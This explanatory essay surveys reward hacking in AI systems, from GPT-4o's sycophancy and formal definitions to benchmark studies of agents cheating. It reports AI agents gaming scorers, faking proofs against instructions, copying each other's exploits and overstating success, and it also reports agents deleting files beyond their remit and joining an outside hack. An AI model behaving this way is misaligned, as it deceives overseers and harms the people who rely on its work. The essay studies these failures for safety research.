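On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first explanation, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

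The two-quality example shows how an added reward could reduce candour without penalising it. Suppose an agent weights pleasing users and being candid equally, and so splits its effort evenly. A new signal then doubles the weight on pleasing users. If each quality is the square root of the effort put into it, the split becomes 80/20, and candour falls from 7.07 to 4.47 although its own weight hasn't changed. The example fits only partly, because flattery takes little effort and may directly contradict a candid answer. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

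OpenAI's checks before release had much the same gap. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users. It later called this the wrong decision.

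It promised to add tests for sycophancy, which it had missed this time, to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release on the basis of testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good.

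## What counts as reward hacking, and whether every imperfect score can be hacked

Researchers use the term reward hacking for a chatbot that flatters its users, a fake compiler that looks up stored answers and an agent that edits its own tests. Zhao and colleagues even used it for gaps in test results that probably came from a lack of ability. A stricter definition has to specify how good a measure a score must be before exploiting it counts as hacking, and how bad the result must be.

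### Three definitions

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition applies easily to people as well as software. But it sets no threshold for how far the result must fall short of that outcome, so it is unclear whether an agent that achieves half of what its designer intended is gaming the specification.

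Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a goal are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′).

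A score is hackable if some change of policy raises it while making the real result worse. If no such change exists, the score and the real result are an unhackable pair.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot scores only for the attic, the score is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner gets 1 point of value from the first and 2 from the second. If the robot scores for the attic and the bedroom, the score is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher score leaves fewer rooms clean. The robot may still ignore the kitchen, because an unhackable score only ensures that a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, not that all the work gets done.

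Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this definition too restrictive and compare everything with a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. Their definition has two parts:

- The score must be a reasonable proxy. Across the situations and actions that occur under the baseline policy, it must have a positive correlation r with the goal.
- Hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for that proxy does worse on the goal than the baseline: J_goal(π) < J_goal(π_baseline).

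The first part excludes scores that nobody would sensibly choose, such as the goal multiplied by −1, and the second excludes merely mediocre results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

In the example with one exploit in 100 candidates, score and quality have a correlation of 0.63, so the score is a reasonable proxy. If the baseline is one random candidate, whose quality averages about zero, best-of-500 is reward hacking because its winner averages −1, but best-of-100 isn't because its winner averages 0.3, even though an exploit wins 63% of the time. A developer who wants to know how often the loop returns an exploit would need to count exploits among the winners rather than compare average quality.

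Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five tasks. The proxy and the goal had a positive correlation under every baseline, and training on the proxy alone always left the goal worse off. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Baseline | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
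| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |

The first three tasks come from Pan and colleagues, who had found a negative correlation between proxy and goal in the motorway task. The new result is positive, probably because it covers ordinary driving, where faster traffic means shorter journeys. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues made the patient's health the goal and the cost of insulin the proxy, roughly the reverse of what Pan and colleagues had done. An agent that spent freely to protect the patient would therefore fail in one paper and succeed in the other, and no definition of reward hacking can settle which goal to use.

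### Failures that look similar

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms for reward hacking or closely related terms. Keeping them separate is better because they affect the score differently and need different fixes.

| Failure | In the pizza shop | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the measure | The boy hands out flyers at the door | It rises, and the owner counts correctly |
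| Tampering with the scorer | The boy adds marks to the owner's tally | It rises, but no longer counts flyers |
| Overfitting | A child keeps using the street that happened to do best last week | It was high last week and is ordinary this week |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The owner counts only new customers. A child finds them on the beach all summer and still goes there in winter | It falls along with the goal |
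| Honest error | A child misreads the map | It is usually low |

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers separate it from gaming, but Skalse and colleagues call the distinction imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if it measures the effects. The distinction still matters in practice, because a better measure would stop the boy at the door but wouldn't help if he could write on the tally.

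In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct score. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent earned less reward as a result, even though the reward was still correct, whereas an agent that games its score would have kept the score high.

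Overfitting needn't make anything worse. The highest scorer among 100 equally good models has an inflated test score, but choosing it does no harm, so neither formal definition counts it as hacking. Overfitting and hacking can overlap, though, as with Blum and Hardt's imaginary coin-tossing entrant, who overfits on purpose.

Honest mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from reward hacking. One program with a bug that its tests don't catch is just a mistake. But if a loop keeps selecting programs with that bug because they run faster and score higher, the loop is exploiting the score, even if each bug was an accident.

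### The boy, the boat and the token ranking

The blue boy is gaming the specification, since he gets flyers redeemed without bringing in many customers. The score is also hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because moving a child from the streets to the door raises the count of redeemed flyers but lowers the number of new customers. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is ordinary children handing out flyers on the streets, where the count tracks new customers well, the boy is hacking the score. If the baseline were a week with no flyers, he would bring in a few extra customers but lose the shop money, so the answer would depend on whether the owner wants customers or profit.

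The best-known example in AI comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent's behaviour in 2016. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had trained the agent to earn points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

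The boat's circling is specification gaming, and switching from finishing to circling fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. It also fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the baseline is human players. If the baseline is an untrained agent that drifts and never finishes either, the circling boat may be no worse, in which case it isn't hacking under that definition.

At Amazon, it is unclear what the goal was. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and earlier in 2026 it began tracking each employee's token use on internal leaderboards, as The Decoder reported in *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon then closed the leaderboard. Several employees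 told 404 Media they suspected the reason was cheating and expensive, wasteful use. Some admitted to cheating, one of them after managers complained about too little AI use.

Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its aim of getting people to use the tools. If that was the whole aim, a needless task counts towards it almost as much as a useful one, and there was little to hack. But Amazon also said that the employees who built the leaderboard wanted to raise awareness of "how AI can accelerate work", according to Analytics Insight's *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin 'Tokenmaxxing'*. Needless tasks don't accelerate work, so by that standard the employees who ran them were gaming the score. Applying Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would require comparing the value of the work, minus the computing bill, before and after the ranking began.

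### Whether the hacker has to know

None of these definitions requires intent, knowledge or a broken rule. Adding any of them would change which cases count.

Reward hacking can happen without anyone breaking a rule. If it required breaking one, the boy and the boat would not count as examples, and the Amazon staff would count only if some policy forbade needless tasks. A designer could then eliminate reward hacking simply by having no rules, even though the shop would be no better off.

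If reward hacking required knowing what the designer wanted, the cheating that Amazon staff admitted to would count. The boat's behaviour would not, because its training gave it points but no information about the purpose of the race. The boy's case would depend on what the owner had told him. This definition seems reasonable for assigning blame but poor for detecting damage, since the shop loses the same amount whatever the boy knew.

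Whether an agent understands the purpose of the score matters more for predicting what it will do after a repair. If the owner bans flyers within 50 metres of the door, a child who was there by chance will go wherever the owner sends him, but one who understood the purpose and ignored it may look for the next spot where regulars pass. For the boat, changing the points is enough to change the behaviour. If an agent understands written instructions, its developer can also state the goal and see whether the agent still exploits the score.

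### The proof that imperfect scores are hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect score is hackable if the set of policies available to the agent contains an open set. Roughly, this means that from some policy, the agent can slightly adjust the probability of every action in every situation, independently and in any direction. Two reward functions on such a set can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one gives every policy the same reward, which is the only case the paper's abstract mentions.

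The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. Write u for the proxy's direction, v for the goal's and θ for the angle between them. Now move the policy a little way along

d = u/|u| − v/|v|.

The proxy rises in proportion to |u|(1 − cos θ), and the goal falls in proportion to |v|(1 − cos θ). This happens unless θ is zero, which means that the two directions are the same.

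Whether a score can be hacked depends on the available policies, as the cleaning robot shows. Scoring only the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot made a fixed choice of rooms. Suppose it can also choose at random, and that it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. Its average score is 0.9 and the owner's average benefit is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the score rises to 1 and the benefit falls to 1.

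Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or requiring it to behave almost predictably, doesn't help, because both sets of policies still contain an open set. But Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, every goal has some proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had overlooked: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equal. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may still be hackable. The robot that scores only for the attic has a hackable score, even though it has just eight sets of rooms to choose from.

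Strictly speaking, a large language model does not meet the open-set condition, because it can face far more situations than it has adjustable parameters, and training therefore cannot change its behaviour in each situation independently. The conclusion probably still holds, because one small parameter change that raises the score and worsens performance on the goal is enough.

### From "can be hacked" to "will be hacked"

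The theorem proves less than it seems to. Here, a score is imperfect if it ranks even one pair of policies differently from the goal, perhaps only by treating them as equal, and hackable if it puts even one pair in the wrong order. The theorem therefore shows only that, when enough policies are available, a score with harmless ties also puts some pairs in the wrong order. It doesn't show how bad those errors are or whether any optimisation loop would find them.

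Suppose the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. This score is hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic once in 200 days scores 0.995 but is worth slightly more to the owner. The difference in worth is only 0.005 of a room, though, and a robot that maximises this score cleans the whole house.

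Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that score low but have wonderful results, which a loop is unlikely to find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which will hardly solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses and weigh each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow from the theorem. They also note that developers had so far usually managed to avoid reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues add that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. Wang and Huang's proof that limited effort makes reward hacking inevitable has a similar gap, since it establishes distortion but doesn't show that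 the work gets worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a way to bound the damage. For a proxy with correlation r, they prove that

goal gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the baseline policy, in standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the baseline's, and it is largest when the new policy often does things that the baseline almost never does. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the goal improves by at least 0.63 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so the goal may have got worse.

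A developer can therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the score. With this penalty, the trained policies beat the baseline on the goal in all five tasks. But the published results use the penalty strength that worked best on the goal. A developer who can't measure the goal would have to guess the strength or estimate it from r.

### Where the score nearly is the goal

If a score ranks everything exactly as the goal does, the theorem gives no reason to expect hacking. Computer-checked mathematics comes close to this. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. If the goal is to prove the statement as written, an accepted proof achieves it, apart from bugs in the checker. If the goal also includes a proof that people can learn from, the score doesn't measure that part.

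Heavy optimisation against this score has produced real mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has solved several of the open ones, including nine posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, using the collection's existing Navier–Stokes statement with only technical changes. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found that solution in 88 hours. Other people had written and reviewed the statements beforehand, so the provers could not choose an easier target.

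Checkable rewards can therefore stay reliable under optimisation pressure. Their weak point is the step before the proof, when someone translates a problem into Lean. If a mistake there makes the Lean statement false, a sound checker will never accept a proof of it, and even a good prover gets no credit. If the mistake leaves the statement true but easier than the original problem, a prover can get credit for doing very little.

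Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found both kinds of error, statements that can't be proved and statements that are too weak, in five widely used sets of test problems. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a program certified 398 of them as real defects. The count includes several versions of the same problems, and 208 of the 398 defects are in a single set. The researchers corrected 20 of the unprovable statements. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, and they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Statements that are too weak inflate scores, and the provers' pass rates fell when the researchers used repaired versions.

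Optimisation favours mistakes that make problems easy, so these mistakes are much more common among the problems a prover solves than among all the problems it tries. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems have such a mistake. If a prover solves 20 of those 30 and only 5 of the other 970, then 80% of its apparent discoveries are worthless, although 97% of the statements are correct. DeepMind's experience seems similar. Its staff regularly run provers over the whole collection and mostly find wrongly stated problems when they inspect the results by hand. Contributors have fixed 291 of these so far, and people check every claimed solution to an open problem. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, mostly solved problems and simple tests, found 14 that didn't match their source, but only 3 of those were weaker than intended.

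Experts can disagree about whether a proof exploited a mistake. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra assumption, which the proof did not need. The two accounts may concern different flaws. If so, Aristotle proved exactly what the statement required, and the fault was in the wording that people had translated.

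*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, calls a successful proof of a wrongly stated theorem its "most dangerous failure mode". It gives three cases that passed several rounds of AI review before a person found counterexamples. But in all three the agent kept leaving a placeholder instead of a proof, so they look more like cases where the failure to prove a false claim in Lean was the warning sign.

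Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have another weakness. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof but not how the solver found the answer. A solver asked which numbers have some property could reply "the numbers with that property" and prove it in one line.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Older versions of Lean had a bug that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". These proofs are good evidence that such provers can exploit loopholes, but not that they always will.

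### A hundred agents and a weak checker

A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment produced both real proofs and exploits in the same run. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the researchers gave 71 problems from the Formal Conjectures collection to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents' instructions were that proofs must be genuine and that any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit. The agents could send messages, post on a public board and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

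In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the submission program that let it leave a theorem's text intact while changing what the symbols meant, so that the statement became trivially true. The kernel correctly verified the proof, but it was a proof of the altered statement. Other agents found the trick in the library and used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes.

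Nine of the 100 agents ignored the instructions and used the exploit, and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, for example by warning the others or filing bug reports, and 62 never noticed. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

This case meets the stricter tests of knowledge and rule-breaking that the boat fails. The instructions stated the goal and forbade the shortcut, and some agents wrote that the threat of losing credit now looked like a bluff because they had seen other agents' fake proofs pass. The DeepMind paper, which skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, nevertheless uses the broad term, specification gaming. It is uncertain whether the run as a whole counts under Laidlaw and colleagues'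 definition. The agents produced 37 real proofs, but the first accepted submission closed a problem for everyone else, so the fakes may have kept honest agents from finishing some real proofs.

A stricter checker would have blocked this exploit. *Formal Conjectures* recommends separate programs that guard against changes to a statement's meaning, along with human inspection. The DeepMind researchers argue that patching the checker becomes a contest in which the exploiters are faster. That worry is fair for most scores but probably less so for this one, because people can settle the statement in advance and only a small part of Lean has to be correct.

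## AI agents that aim at the scorer instead of the task

In best-of-n, an exploit turns up by chance and the selection rule keeps it. Current AI agents can instead read the tests, work out how the scoring program grades answers and write one to suit it, as some of DeepMind's 100 agents did with the flawed proof checker. This is the adversarial failure on Manheim and Garrabrant's list, with the AI system as the adversary. An agent can fail this way without being hostile, as long as it puts the score first when the score and the goal conflict.

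### When the search is no longer blind

Suppose only one random candidate in a million uses a particular loophole. Best-of-100 would return a candidate that uses it about once in 10,000 batches, and random sampling would need about 693,000 candidates for an even chance of finding it. Now suppose an agent reads the test files, notices the loophole in 80% of its runs and uses it in half of those. It would exploit the loophole in 40% of its runs, with one candidate per run.

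The usual remedies for overoptimisation are much less effective here. Trying fewer candidates doesn't help if the first one is an exploit. A KL penalty helps only if the original model rarely cheats. Raising the rate of exploits from one in a million to 40% requires a KL divergence of about 4.9 nats, but if the original model already cheats in 40% of runs, the trained model can keep cheating at that rate without incurring any KL penalty.

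The exploits take a few broad forms. Some agents write code that handles the visible tests as special cases, like the fake C compiler that looked up stored answers. Others find the answers instead of working them out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by the research institute MIRI, cites an audit in which the software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts at programming problems by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. Still other agents alter or mislead the check itself. Blocking one exploit may lead the agent to use another, and Rogero gives several examples.

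The most serious known case began in July 2026, when an automated scorer marked OpenAI's agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately began to communicate, and many looked for ways to fool the scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined a hack of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

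### Early measurements

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them, so a failure to understand the request doesn't explain the behaviour.

METR also tried different instructions on one task, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model hacked the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. These differences may be due to chance. With 20 runs per prompt, for example, a rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

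Deciding whether a run was a hack usually takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by giving agents programming tasks whose tests conflict with the written instructions. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures cheating directly. But because honest work can never succeed, the pass rate may be a poor guide to how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where they can often earn the same score honestly.

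### An optional shortcut

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents a real choice. Their tasks involve predicting a number or a label from a table of data, with 50 measurements in each row. The agent sees its score on a public test and tries to improve it. A hidden test then measures the same thing without the shortcut. There are three kinds of task:

- In the first, each row belongs to a source such as a particular customer. Part of the answer depends on the measurements, and part is a fixed amount peculiar to that customer. An agent can estimate the fixed amount by averaging the customer's other rows. This works on the public test, which has the same customers as the training data, but fails on the hidden test, where all the customers are new.
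- In the second, rows in the public test have near-copies in the training data with the same answer, so the agent can copy it. The hidden test has no such copies.
- In the third, the labels are coin tosses. Nobody can honestly predict more than 50% of them, so an agent can raise its public score only by fitting the particular labels in that test.

The researchers ran seven agents 180 times each. In half the runs, they added a rule that warned against shortcuts, including repeated customers and duplicated rows. Two language models judged each final submission and, on average, classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A third model, from a different family than any of the agents, classified 59.5% as reward hacking.

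| Agent | Hacking without the rule | Hacking with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, it hacked 46.8% of the time. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. They hacked in 40 of 71 runs with the request and 35 of 63 without it.

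The figure for runs without the rule may include agents that made a reasonable guess about future data that turned out to be wrong. They were told only to get the best score, and averaging a customer's past values is a good technique if the same customers will come back. The judges were also told to count a submission as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led to it. The 54.0% is better evidence, because those agents had read a warning about these specific shortcuts.

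Prasad and colleagues report that the agents often recognised what they were doing. In runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness at least 88% of the time, though merely naming the shortcut counted as awareness. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the result anyway. Only the cases where an agent questioned the shortcut and still submitted the result clearly resemble what METR had described.

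Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with repeated customers, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels. In the runs with random labels, they often read labels that the instructions had forbidden them to read. The judges counted this as hacking only if it affected the final submission, so a stricter definition would have given a higher rate.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The agents in that experiment are no longer the newest. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

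*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, and 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, while the four models with downloadable weights range from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

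The gap between the top and bottom of this list is far too large to be noise, but the order among the leaders is less certain. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario can move a model several places. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, this would be neglect of an attribute omitted from the objective, in this case the other team's need for the file. Such neglect needn't involve any attempt to deceive a scorer.

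Gray Swan pays for its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why the rates don't compare

Somebody who set the 76.1% average for Claude Opus 4.6 on BAITBENCH beside the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test might conclude that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Newer Claude models may well cheat less. Gray Swan's own figure for the older Claude Opus 5 is 14.1%, which is a fairer comparison because the test is the same. But most of the difference between 76.1% and 4.1% could come from the tests. A hacking rate combines at least three things:

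rate = chance that a shortcut exists × chance that the agent finds it × chance that the agent then uses it.

Suppose an agent finds 80% of shortcuts and uses 70% of those it finds. It will use a shortcut on 56% of tasks if every task has one, but on only 5.6% if one task in ten has one.

In DeepMind's experiment with mathematical proofs, 14% of all the agents used the exploit, but 37% of those that noticed it did. Opportunity also matters. In METR's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 hacked about 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the scoring function as on the other tasks.

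Researchers also calculate cheating rates from different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all results and 37.1% of all passes. The study also gives a "cheat propensity" of 33.0% for the same runs, which presumably includes attempts that failed.

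Earlier audits of a similar benchmark found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Only the 3.4% is, like the 37.1%, a share of successful runs, and even those two figures come from different tasks, models and detection methods.

| Test | Opportunity to cheat | What the rate counts | Result |
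|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | A planted shortcut in every task | Final submissions that relied on it | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks with room for shortcuts | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Kouremetis | Cybersecurity tasks with published solutions | Successful runs that involved cheating | 37.1% on average |

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports much lower rates for 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to skip a step or tamper with a check, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. According to Rogero, Thaman also found that models that did not hack on standard tasks may start to hack on harder versions. A 0% rate may therefore mean only that the tasks were easy enough to complete honestly.

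The effect of instructions also varies widely between tests. When Kouremetis added a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This effect was much larger than the one on BAITBENCH, although eight models still produced passes by cheating and four cheated more. Specific bans may work better than general advice. In a small preliminary trial by Prasad and colleagues, agents cheated in none of four runs with explicit bans, such as one on training with test data, and in four of five runs when the researchers removed them. The runs were too few, and differed too much in length, to be conclusive.

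Other agents' behaviour may matter more than the wording. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

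Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. So the DeepMind agents that found a fake proof in the shared library were not an isolated case. However, telling agents that passing the tests is enough could sound like permission to cheat, so the 33% may not apply to a team with stricter instructions.

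It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. They can find more shortcuts, but they also need them less often. The studies Rogero lists disagree. Cursor found that more capable models generally do hack more, except for GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found the same, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, though probably in part because the stronger models were better at the work.

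Outside tests, nobody plants the shortcuts or knows how many there are. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection.

### How training teaches the habit

In reinforcement learning, a successful exploit gets the same reward as a correct solution. Suppose an agent hacks in 2% of its attempts and always gets full marks when it does, while its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. Suppose each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share of attempts by its average score, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The odds of hacking then grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, each round. After five rounds, the agent hacks in 89% of attempts.

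If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the same five rounds raise the rate from 2% to only 3.3%. Real training is less tidy, and honest attempts should improve during it. But the example shows why the habit should form fastest on tasks that are too hard for the model, and why a few early exploits can matter so much.

An agent trained like this might learn one trick, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In the pizza shop, a child who wants to bring in new customers and a child who wants marks on the tally might both look for customers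 in the streets until somebody tries the doorway.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
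3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described only what the grader and the developer preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. For a choice such as breaking a promise, the measure is

gap = rate when the grader rewards it and the developer opposes it − rate when the preferences are swapped.

The gap ranges from −100 points, if the model always follows the developer, to 100, if it always follows the grader. The researchers needed this contrast because early trials were ambiguous. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each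 time.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. A late snapshot broke it in 87% of runs if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

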